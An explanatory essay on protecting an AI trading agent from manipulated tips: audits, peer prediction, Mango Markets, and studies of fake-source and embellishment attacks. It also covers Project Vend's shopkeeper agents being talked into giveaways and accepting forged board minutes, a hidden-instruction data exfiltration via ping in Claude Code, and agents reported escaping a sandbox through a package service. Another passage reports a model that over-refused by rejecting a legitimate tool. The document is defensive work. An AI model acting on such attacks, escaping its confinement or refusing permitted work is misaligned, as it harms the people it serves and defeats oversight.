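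The manager succeeds with a probability of at least 99% if

k ≥ constant × 1/(β × α³ × ε⁴), and

k₀ ≥ constant × log(1/(α × β × ε))/(β × ε²)

Neither formula contains n, so a manager has to rate no more items out of a million than out of a hundred thousand. Each rater has to do eight times as much work if the share of reliable raters halves, and 16 times as much if ε halves. The manager's work only roughly quadruples when ε halves. Steinhardt and colleagues show that the manager's work is close to the minimum for any method, at least when α is no larger than β.

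The method has four steps:

1. The manager assigns the items and collects the ratings.
2. For each rater, software estimates which items that person would put in the top share β after rating all of them. Two raters will rarely have rated the same item, so the software fills the gaps from patterns across the whole table of ratings. It looks for a table with as few distinct patterns as possible, because reliable raters agree with one another and their rows should look alike.
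3. It compares each rater's estimated list with the manager's own ratings, and keeps the αn raters whose lists score best.
4. It averages those lists and uses the average to draw the final selection.

This relies on the reliable raters forming one large group that agrees. If a fraction α of the raters is reliable, there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size, or five if α is 20%. The manager needs only enough ratings to tell which group is right.

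The manager's own ratings are necessary when fewer than half of the raters are reliable. Manipulators could then copy the reliable raters' behaviour exactly, but with the items shuffled. The two groups would look equally consistent, so the manager could not tell from their ratings alone which one was honest.

To prevent a kind of spam, the software lets each rater endorse at most a share β of the items. Without that cap, a rater who gave top marks to half the items at random would have more influence than an honest rater who liked only a tenth of them.

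### What the proof assumes

A second theorem covers m items and n raters, where m is at least n, and lets the manager choose an acceptable chance of failure, δ:

k ≥ constant × log³(1/δ)/(β × α³ × ε⁴) × m/n, and

k₀ ≥ constant × log(1/(α × β × ε × δ))/(β × ε²)

The selection's average quality is then at most (L + 1) × ε + ε₀ below the best possible. L and ε₀ measure how loosely the reliable raters' opinions track the manager's. For example, if every item is either good or bad and reliable raters agree with the manager 60% of the time, L is 5 and ε₀ is 0, so the average quality is at most 6ε below the best possible. Reliable raters can therefore be harsh, lenient or often wrong, provided they tend to rank better items higher.

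The honest members of the fund must also make their mistakes independently. If they all follow the same overly optimistic newsletter, this assumption fails even if no one lies. The manager should rate items after everyone else, so that manipulators can't adapt to the manager's ratings, and those ratings must be right on average.

These requirements are high for a small fund. The constants are unspecified, but if they were 1, α and β were both 50%, and ε were 0.2, the manager would have to rate about 150 items and each of the other raters 10,000. Steinhardt and colleagues think the other raters' number can probably be reduced. The example fund gets only about 50 honest tips a year, and its members choose which tokens to talk about.

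The fund could still use this idea. Suppose 20 of its 100 members are honest, all 100 rate the same 50 tokens, and the ratings fall into five groups of 20. The operator picks ten tokens at random and investigates them properly. If half of all tokens are good, a group whose ratings are unrelated to the truth has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten findings. The chance that at least one of the four dishonest groups does so is about 0.4%.

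But Dana's group can rate 49 tokens honestly and lie only about the one she wants to sell. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the average quality of the selection, and one worthless token among 25 good ones lowers the average by only 0.04. The operator will notice the lie only if her token is among the ten it investigates, and the chance of that is 20%.

### The arithmetic of random audits

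The same calculation applies to any check that is too expensive to run on every tip, such as spending an afternoon tracing who owns a token's supply. If each audit costs $100, auditing all 50 tips the fund follows in a year would cost half its $10,000 profit. Auditing a random fifth of them would cost $1,000.

If the fund audits a share a of all tips, the chance of catching at least one of k bad ones is

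1 − (1 − a)^k

If the agent audits each tip independently with probability a = 20%, the chance that it audits at least one bad tip is 20% when a user submits one and 89% when they submit ten. Suppose each audit takes place before the purchase and always detects manipulation. A user who submits a bad tip then gains G with probability 1 − a and incurs a penalty F with probability a, so they can't expect to profit if F is at least G × (1 − a)/a.

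| Share of tips audited | Chance of catching a single bad tip | Chance of catching at least one of ten | Average number that succeed before the first catch | Penalty that deters a single $5,000 strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 19 | $95,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 9 | $45,000 |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | 4 | $20,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 1 | $5,000 |

Audits work best against people who have to repeat a manipulation to make it worthwhile. If Dana plans ten pump trades at $516 each, and the fund audits 20% of tips and bans her the first time it catches her, she can expect to make about $1,840 instead of $5,160. The same audits would miss a single large strike 80% of the time. Deterring a $5,000 strike would take a $20,000 penalty, which is a fifth of the fund's value and more than most members could pay. An auditor who sometimes condemns honest tips also introduces slashing errors.

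The fund can do better by auditing large purchases more often. If it audits every purchase above $1,000 and a fifth of the rest, a bad tip that escapes audit can cost it at most $1,000. The software should choose at random which of the smaller purchases to audit, and only after the tip arrives. Otherwise Dana will send her bad tips on days when nobody is checking.

The 89% figure also depends on one catch being enough to stop Dana. If she sends ten bad tips from ten accounts, the fund will probably catch at least one, but on average eight will get through. Catching one tip helps stop the others only if the operator can tell that the accounts belong to the same person.

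### Scoring users against one another

When nobody can find out the truth even afterwards, the fund can compare its members' reports with one another. This is called peer prediction, and Steinhardt and colleagues credit it to a 2005 paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser. It treats each report as a forecast of what another person will report, and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. It doesn't simply pay people for agreeing, because that would tempt them to give the most popular answer.

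Suppose the fund asks members to inspect a token's code and report whether it looks safe, and suppose half of all tokens are sound. A careful member judges a sound token safe 80% of the time and an unsound one safe 30% of the time. A member who judges a token safe should expect a 66% chance that a second careful member will agree. A member who judges it unsafe should expect only a 41% chance that the second will call it safe.

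The fund forecasts a 66% chance that the second member will report "safe" if the first member reports "safe", and a 41% chance if the first member reports "unsafe". It scores this forecast against the second member's actual report, as 1 minus the squared error, so it doesn't need to know whether the code was sound. If the second member is honest, the first member does best by being honest too, because lying lowers the score by about 0.06 points on average.

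The weakness appears when members coordinate:

| What the members do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Everyone inspects the code and reports honestly | 0.77 |
| Everyone reports "safe" without looking | 0.89 |
| One member honestly reports "unsafe" while everyone else reports "safe" | 0.65 |

The colluders do less work and earn more, and the one honest member who finds a fault earns the least. Dana's accounts could collude in the same way, and would also profit from selling the token.

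The operator could audit some reports by using its own inspection as the second report. But if the operator is only as perceptive as a careful member, it would have to audit 79% of reports before members did better by being honest than by colluding. If it audited only 20%, it would have to make an audited score count about 15 times as much as an ordinary one to get the same result.

According to Steinhardt and colleagues, later peer-prediction methods typically assume that raters want to maximise their payment, that raters' errors follow a simple statistical pattern, or that the system soon learns how accurate each rater was. A manipulator who stands to gain outside the payment scheme violates the first assumption and can deliberately violate the second.

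### Mango Markets and a price that its borrower controlled

An automatic check can work as designed and still be worthless if the person it checks controls the evidence. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of MNGO, the token of Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform that runs on self-executing code. He then used contracts tied to that price as collateral to withdraw about $110 million of other users' cryptocurrency, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

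Mango's software did check his collateral, automatically valuing it at market prices, but he had just set those prices himself. A high price is good evidence that a token is valuable only if pushing a worthless token to the same price would be too expensive.

Faking a price in a small market costs very little. In a pool of $20,000 and 20,000 tokens, like the one Dana used for her pump trade, she could double the price by buying about $8,300 worth of tokens. If nobody else traded before she sold them all back, the round trip would cost her less than $50 at a fee of 0.3% per trade. An agent could make this more expensive by using the median price from five separate pools, which would force her to move the price in three of them, or by averaging the price over a week, which would force her to keep it high while other people sold.

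The courts have so far been an unreliable fallback. In 2024, a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the first two convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that the Justice Department then had to decide whether to retry him on the two vacated charges.

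On the wire fraud charge, the judge reasoned that Eisenberg had made no false representation, because the platform had valued the collateral itself. Mango had no terms of service, and the word "borrow" on its website wasn't a promise to repay. Prosecutors appealed in December 2025. According to DL News's account of their brief, they cited a user guide that required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral, and argued that Mango's algorithm was no different from the software banks use to approve loans.

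The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that the judge assessed the alleged manipulation of MNGO on other exchanges by its effect on the wider market, where Mango's own rules were irrelevant. He didn't accept that anything a platform's code allows is lawful.

The victims in a second case were automated traders. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno designed "lure" transactions to attract trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain, then substituted other transactions and took about $25 million. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026, after their trial ended with a hung jury. She relied expressly on the Eisenberg ruling, according to the law firm Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026). The lures had made no false promise, so prosecutors had not proved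 a material misrepresentation. She took no view on whether the brothers behaved morally or committed crimes that prosecutors didn't charge, as Protos' *Code is Law* points out.

Both rulings come from trial judges in the same New York district, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't count on fraud law to deter people who feed an agent misleading evidence without saying anything false. Dana's invented exchange listing is different because it is a false statement. Both judges also noted that there were no terms of use, so a fund would presumably have a stronger case if its terms required recommenders to disclose what they own.

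### Fake web pages that appear to agree

An agent that checks a tip on the web relies on evidence anyone can publish. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren et al., 2026) measured how easily planted pages can change what an agent recommends. Its test, SearchGEO, gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The researchers took real search results and replaced one to three of the ten entries with pages promoting a particular product or service. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer recommended that product or service.

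Overall success ranged from 0.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% on GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash. The type of attack mattered as much as the model:

| What the attacker plants | Average success, 13 models | Highest success on any model |
|---|---|---|
| A command hidden in a page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| A false fact hidden in a page's code | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A search summary that doesn't match its page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
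| One page from a fake institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages of different kinds that appear to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A fake authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Hidden commands hardly ever worked, which suggests that developers have made progress against prompt injection. False evidence, which contains no command for a filter to detect, worked much better.

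The researchers then varied the number of planted pages for Gemini 3 Flash. With one, two and three different sources that seemed to agree, success rose from 39% to 55% to 77%. Neither repeating one institutional source up to three times nor changing the pages' position in the results made much difference. The model apparently recognised repetition but treated different-looking pages as independent. If each page deserves a likelihood ratio of 4 when its author is honest, an agent that starts at 50% and multiplies the ratios for all three ends up 98% sure, even though it should have stayed at 50% if one person wrote them all to support a lie.

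Even when the chain of citations failed to win the recommendation, the answer still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim in 15% of cases. Asking the model to review its own work may not reveal the manipulation. In one part of the test, models rated the credibility of their own successfully manipulated answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while a separate model that had no information about the attack rated them at 0.30.

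A prompt telling the agent to scrutinise sources, cross-check claims and look for injected commands reduced the attack success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7. Running the models inside OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, made DeepSeek and MiniMax less vulnerable but Gemini slightly more vulnerable overall. On Gemini, the success rate of attacks involving fake institutions rose by 31.8 percentage points.

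Good results on product questions didn't carry over to riskier ones. Chen and colleagues asked two of the most resistant models which add-on to install in OpenClaw for ten high-stakes jobs, and planted three pages about a nonexistent add-on. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the fake add-on all ten times and gave the exact command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended it, but it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases when the search results were clean, and in eight of them it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons altogether. For the fund, GPT's behaviour increases the damage from manipulation, while Claude's reduces the benefit of listening to recommendations.

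The test assumes that the attacker has already got the planted pages into the top search results. That could be difficult for a common medical question, but Dana's pages might be the only ones about a token created last week. GPT-5.4-mini was both a tested model and the judge, although its verdicts matched those of Claude Opus 4.7 on a sample. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents need software that traces where claims come from and checks whether sources are independent, because a warning in the prompt can't do either.

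### Descriptions written by the seller

Some false evidence is in the options being compared. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, built a benchmark in which an agent picks the best of several papers, products or job applicants after someone has embellished one of the worse ones.

The researchers kept the quality gap between options small, because a strong model will pick an obviously better option whatever is claimed about the others. In the shopping tasks, the best product met every requirement and each alternative missed exactly one. The best job applicant met three criteria and the others met two. The researchers then added a claim to one of the weaker options, such as "Sold more than 10k+ items in last month", a fake endorsement from a chief executive, a competing job offer, or a command telling the agent to select it. Comparing the agent's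 choices before and after this change separates the effect of the claim from ordinary mistakes.

The models, which included Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, frequently chose the embellished option even though they could identify the best one. Several of these models are now old. Because the gaps between options are small, a wrong choice does the user relatively little harm, so the test measures how easily a claim can sway an agent rather than how much damage the claim does.

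High sales and a degree from a famous university are real evidence of quality when they are true, and an agent that sees only the text can't tell when they're false, so calling all of this bias is a little inaccurate. Tang and colleagues treat the option's quality as unchanged because they know the claim is invented. A human recruiter with the same CV and no way to contact the university might make the same mistake. The agent needs access to sales records or a graduate register that the seller or applicant can't edit more than it needs better reasoning.

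### Claims that nobody can check in time

An agent could not use a register to check a tip from the developer who knows that a rival's product is late. Her information is valuable because nobody has published it, and the price will have moved by the time the rival announces the delay. Waiting for confirmation also reduces the profit in Dana's case. If the profit left in an honest listing tip falls from $200 to $50 by the time the exchange updates its page, the value of the check falls from $157 to about $36.

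The agent can look for indirect signs instead. A rival whose product is late might cancel a demonstration or extend a contractor's job. Suppose each sign is twice as likely if the story is true as if it is false. If one tip in ten is manipulative, two independent signs raise the odds that the story is true from 9:1 to 36:1, which is enough for the fund to buy. If half of all such tips are manipulative, the fund needs five signs. A fund that has kept most manipulators out can therefore act on much weaker evidence.

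Stories such as the one about the friend at the exchange leave no evidence to check. The agent could trust a tip less when nobody can check it. If 80% of manipulative tips and 40% of honest ones are uncheckable, the likelihood ratio of honest to manipulative is 0.5, and the chance that such a tip is honest falls from 90% to 82%. The agent would discount the developer's tip as much as Dana's.

Other recommendations rest on predictions, which can't be checked yet. A regular customer who says she would buy a new lemonade every week if the shop stocked it may be honest and still change her mind. The shop's agent can record her exact prediction and compare it with her later purchases, but it has to decide how much lemonade to order before it has that data, so the comparison only helps it judge her next suggestion.

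## Limiting what a recommendation can make the agent do

If the shop's agent orders one case of the lemonade first, and more only after that case has sold, it doesn't need to know whether the customer will keep her word. A small first order limits the loss from a bad suggestion even when the agent wrongly believes it. The best evidence on such limits comes from Project Vend, a series of small shops run by language models, because its customers spent months trying to talk the shopkeeper into bad deals.

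### A shopkeeper that could sell below cost

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's first *Project Vend* report describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and used Slack to talk to its customers, who were Anthropic staff.

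Some of the staff's suggestions were useful. When someone asked for a Dutch chocolate milk, Claudius quickly found two suppliers, and it began taking pre-orders for unusual items at an employee's suggestion. But it missed a chance to profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru (a Scottish soft drink) that cost $15 online. Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

The staff also persuaded it to issue many discount codes, and other customers then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube, a heavy novelty item that one employee had requested as a joke. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and the sharpest fall in the shop's value came from buying a lot of cubes to sell at a loss.

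One employee asked why the shop offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It had instructions to make a profit, but nothing in the setup that Anthropic describes would have blocked a sale below cost, so prices depended entirely on whether the model stuck to its decisions.

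### A supervisor and a checklist

For the next phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and changed the shop in several ways at once. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) lists the main changes:

- Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item in stock.
- It could send payment links, and so collect a customer's money before ordering.
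- When someone requested a new product, its instructions made it research the price and delivery time before answering.
- It still had no way to pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase.
- A second agent, named Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently.

The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved. But Cash also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the whole price of an item, while a discount gave up only part of it. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency and approved about eight times as many.

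Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of its chief executive, and counts the compulsory research among the changes that helped most. Nobody tested the changes separately, so this is a judgement. The staff had also begun to tire of haggling, which would have reduced discounts whoever managed the shop.

The rise in refunds points to an easy mistake, which is to write a rule that covers only discounts. Under such a rule, a customer who can't get $10 off a $40 item may still get the full $40 back. The shop needed a limit on the total value of everything it gave away, with some exception for faulty goods.

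Both agents also missed problems that neither the checklist nor the sales targets covered. An employee proposed a contract for 400 pounds of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Cash called the idea brilliant. Another employee then told the agents that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When the staff were choosing a name for the new chief executive, someone claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", then asked to change the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir had become the actual chief executive, and people had to step in to restore Cash.

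### The forged board papers

In November 2025, Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom test both versions. Joanna Stern, who loaded the machine, described the results in an article that To Vima republished.

The older version kept to its rules while only a handful of journalists were in the chat, but then nearly 70 joined. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced that everything would be free for a day. Another made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told Claudius it was breaking that rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

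The newer version, with Cash in charge, did better for a while. It ended the free promotion and turned down requests for lower prices and special stock. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story returned with a PDF stating that the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. She added forged minutes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and told the shop to stop selling for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash, who eventually accepted it, and everything became free again.

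Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the model lost track of its goals more easily because its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, had filled up. An Anthropic manager added that this model had fewer guardrails than the versions the company sells. Both factors may have contributed, but in the Mihir affair Claudius had already accepted an unsupported story about who ran the business, so the agents' tendency to accept anyone's claims about authority was probably a separate problem.

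### Why the supervisor believed the same story

A forgery gets past both a shopkeeper and a supervisor with probability

chance that it fools the shopkeeper × chance that it then fools the supervisor too

If a forgery fools the shopkeeper and the supervisor 30% of the time each, and their mistakes are unrelated, it gets past both 9% of the time. If the supervisor accepts every forgery the shopkeeper accepts, the rate is 30%, the same as with no supervisor.

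Claudius and Cash ran on the same model, and Anthropic acknowledges that they shared many blind spots. Anthropic attributes many of the shop's problems to training the model to be helpful, which leads it to treat customers as a friend would, and Cash had the same training. Some of the requests Cash approved were presumably reasonable, but a supervisor that approves eight requests out of nine can't prevent much.

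The two agents also relied on the same evidence, since Cash learned about the board's decision from Claudius. Another company's model might have been less likely to accept the forged papers, but it would still have had no other evidence. Either model would have needed independent data, such as a list of the people who could change the shop's rules, in a file that no customer could edit.

A supervisor might also do better if it didn't see the adviser's argument. The vigilance harness hides that argument from the query that rates the action, and a shop could do the same. A model asked whether to cut every price to zero, and given no reason to, would probably refuse. But the supervisor would also miss good reasons for unusual decisions, such as needing to clear food that expires tomorrow.

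### Andon Labs' shops in 2026

At least one newer agent has resisted a forgery. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. One journalist had Claude write a fake letter on hotel letterhead, naming senior Fortune staff, to make a request look official. Vendo rejected it. The result is encouraging, but the journalists had been asking for things like firearms and marijuana, which a model has other reasons to refuse. A forged letter asking for cheap snacks would be closer to the newspaper trial.

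Vendo also lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived together, and recorded purchases it hadn't made. A spending cap that relied on such records would use an incorrect total.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and gave its agent, Luna, a company credit card and $100,000, the same amount as the example fund. Observer reported monthly costs of about $14,300 and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000, but no case of a customer manipulating Luna. Luna may have had too few customers to show whether they could manipulate it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises a visit in September that found no customers.

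Luna has also made a mistake when nobody was trying to deceive it. It dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten a policy it wrote itself, and someone had to remind it. If an agent can forget its own rules during ordinary work, a developer shouldn't rely on its memory to enforce a spending limit.

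Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, says the agent makes most decisions without human input and asks "the Board" about broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic uncertainties. A successful manipulation wouldn't prompt a question, because the agent would see nothing to be uncertain about.

### Keeping the rules out of the model's reach

The forged minutes worked because Claudius's rules and the journalist's PDF both reached the model as text to interpret. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats a program that might be hostile. A separate program, called a reference monitor, checks every action the model requests against a written policy before the action runs.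 If the policy forbids selling below cost, the monitor blocks such a sale even if customers have convinced the model that the board has abolished prices.

The paper proposes three kinds of protection, one of which is to keep instructions separate from data. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending a command and a customer's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent because they process everything as one stream. Developers can label users' messages as data and train the model not to obey them, but persistent attackers have repeatedly bypassed this. The paper acknowledges that even with separation, false data could still influence what an agent does, for example through the details it passes to a tool, which in the fund are the token and the amount.

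Another protection is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. The fund's agent needs to buy and sell tokens for the fund's own wallet. It doesn't need permission to send tokens to other people, edit trust scores or change its own limits, and withholding that permission prevents anyone from manipulating it into doing those things.

Such restrictions work only if they cover every way to get the same result. The paper describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which needed a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for "ping", a tool for testing network connections. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and send them out inside the address that ping looked up. The fund would have a similar gap if it capped purchases but let the agent lend money to a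 token's founders.

The paper's remaining proposal is information-flow control, in which software labels each piece of data with its source and tracks where it goes. The fund could then refuse any purchase that depends on Dana's recommendation and exceeds her personal limit. But when a model reads many labelled messages together, the software has to assume that the result depends on all of them. After a week of chat, every purchase would be labelled with the names of most of the fund's 100 members. The researchers regard this as an open problem. A small fund could avoid it by showing the model one member's tip at a time, but then the model couldn't compare tips.

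One objection is that a capable agent will find a way out of any software that confines it, as OpenAI's agents did during internal tests in July 2026. They used a shared service for downloading software packages to reach the internet and communicate with one another, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The paper argues that the agents exploited gaps in the enforcement, because the package service could make requests that nobody checked. That is a fair description, but it does little to reassure a developer who can't be sure of having found every gap. A fund whose agent needs only two commands, buy and sell, has far fewer places to check for gaps than a company whose agents write and run their own programs.

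For the fund, the harder problem is deciding what the policy should forbid. Software can enforce a spending limit of $1,000 a day, but it can't prevent every foolish purchase within that limit. If a user's lie persuades the agent to buy a permitted token in a permitted amount, the agent breaks no rule. How much a lie can cost the fund therefore depends on the numerical limits in the policy.

### What a smaller purchase changes

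In the small pump trade, Dana buys $1,000 worth of a thinly traded token, talks the fund into buying it and then sells. Lowering the fund's limit per tip reduces her gain, but it also reduces the profit on honest advice:

| Most the fund spends on one tip | Dana's gain from the pump trade | Loss on a worthless token | Profit on an average honest tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $516 | $5,000 | $200 |
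| $1,000 | $95 | $1,000 | $40 |
| $200 | $19 | $200 | $8 |

Cutting the limit from $5,000 to $1,000 also cuts the profit on each good trade to a fifth, so 50 honest tips earn $2,000 a year instead of $10,000. Buying two worthless tokens still cancels the year's profit. Lowering the limit therefore doesn't let the fund tolerate a larger share of manipulated tips.

It does protect the fund from ruin, since losing $100,000 now takes 100 worthless tokens instead of 20. It also strengthens other defences. A $50 account fee hardly matters to someone who makes $516, but it takes more than half of a $95 gain and exceeds a $19 gain.

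Dana can win back some of the money by buying more of the token before the fund does. If she spends $10,000 before the fund spends $1,000, she gains $560, more than she made from the small trade under the old limit. The fund then has a heavy loss on its tokens, so she would probably do this only with an account she was ready to abandon. The cap guarantees that one tip can't cost the fund more than $1,000, but Dana can still make more than $95.

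The limit can also depend on the market. Suppose the fund spends at most $5,000 or 1% of the dollars in a token's trading pool, whichever is less. In Dana's pool, which starts with $20,000, that is about $200. In a pool of $2 million, the fund can spend the full $5,000, but its purchase moves the price so little that Dana's $1,000 trade gains her only about $5. The rule restricts the agent mainly in small markets, where manipulation is cheap. Private information is also worth most in those markets, so the fund would give up many of the tips that ElizaOS's designers had hoped to collect.

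### Limits that count every account together

Limiting how much the fund spends on each recommendation does little to stop someone with several accounts. If the limit is $1,000 and five of Dana's accounts recommend the same token, the fund puts $5,000 into the pool and she makes $516 again. With ten accounts, she makes $1,131.

The fund could limit its total spending on any one token to $1,000, whoever recommends it. Dana would then need a different token for each trade, and ten tokens would earn her $950. A weekly limit on all purchases that follow tips would slow her down, but even a limit of $2,000 a week would allow $104,000 of purchases in a year, more than the fund has.

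A loss budget closes this gap. The software starts with $5,000 set aside for acting on tips. It subtracts the full cost of each purchase and adds back the cash the fund receives from each sale. Paper profits don't count, so a pump trade can't refill the budget. When the budget runs out, the agent stops buying on anyone's advice until a person has investigated. Until somebody refills the budget, tips can't cost the fund more than $5,000 in total, however many accounts Dana opens.

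Dana could also empty the budget on purpose, or by accident while robbing the fund. Buying five worthless tokens at $1,000 each would use it up and shut out all the honest members. If that happened in January and nobody investigated until December, the fund would lose its $5,000 and miss about $2,000 in profit from honest members' recommendations. The fund could reserve $4,000 for members with verified identities or long records and leave $1,000 for everyone else, so that new accounts could waste only $1,000. The developer with news of her rival's delay would then have to compete with strangers for that $1,000 unless she was willing to give her name.

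### Price limits and delays

The fund can also limit the price it pays. Suppose it won't pay an average price more than 5% above the token's price on the day before the tip, counting the effect of its own purchase. In Dana's pool, it can then spend at most $1,000 if nobody has moved the price. Anything she buys in advance raises the price and reduces what the fund may spend, so she can gain at most about $12.

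This works better than a spending cap against pump trades in thin markets, but Dana can still get around it by raising the price several days early and keeping it there, if she can afford to buy from everyone who sells. The limit also doesn't block purchases of a worthless token with a steady price, so a founder with millions of free tokens can still sell the fund $1,000 worth. And it rejects some excellent tips, because a token's price often rises quickly when good news about it is true.

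Waiting a day before each purchase gives independent data time to arrive and other members time to object. If the delay cuts the profit on an honest tip from $200 to $150, and one tip in ten is manipulative, the delay costs the fund an average of $45 per tip. The fund saves $5,000 each time it avoids a worthless token, so the delay pays for itself if it helps the fund reject at least nine more of every hundred manipulative tips. A random delay would also make Dana's timing harder, since she would have to hold her tokens without knowing when the fund would buy.

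### Actions the agent can undo

Some mistakes do little harm because someone can reverse them. The newspaper returned the PlayStation, but the snacks people took while prices were zero were gone, and the fish stayed in the newsroom. An agent can therefore act more freely on a recommendation when it can undo the action. For example, a coding agent can try a user's favourite library in a separate copy of the program and delete the copy if the tests fail.

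Token purchases are only partly reversible. The fund can sell at any time, but if it sells after Dana does, it recovers only $4,484 of the $5,000 it spent. Buying in stages helps more than being able to sell. The agent might spend $1,000, wait a week, sell a small part to see what price it gets, and only then buy more.

Taking payment first avoids the need to reverse anything. If a customer pays the full cost of a tungsten cube before the shop orders it, the shop won't lose money on the sale. When a stranger offered to prepay for 300 coffees to give away at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, the agent there could accept without judging the stranger's motives, provided that the price covered the cost and the payment had cleared. The fund can't do this, because it pays for the purchases its members recommend.

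### Asking a person

A person can apply common sense that nobody wrote into the policy, as the employee who knew about the onion law did. But people approve things they shouldn't. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats people as a weak link because they misunderstand permission requests and set policies too loosely. In Anthropic's shop, every purchase by Claudius went through a person, but Anthropic doesn't report how often that person refused.

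The example fund follows about 50 tips a year, so one person could review them all. Suppose each review takes $20 worth of time and the reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of honest tips. If one tip in ten is manipulative and recommends a worthless token, the reviewer has to stop about 70% of the manipulative tips for the fund to break even on $5,000 purchases. A reviewer who read only the agent's summary would find that difficult, because the agent might retell Dana's story more convincingly. The review request should show facts computed by ordinary software, such as the age of her account, the size of the pool and what the tokens would fetch if the fund sold them immediately.

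Reviewers also aren't available overnight, and the developer's news may lose its value by morning. The fund could let the agent spend up to $1,000 immediately, within its loss budget, and hold the other $4,000 until a person approves. An honest tip would then earn about $40 overnight, and could earn more if the price hadn't moved by morning. A worthless token would cost the fund $1,000 if the reviewer caught it in the morning.
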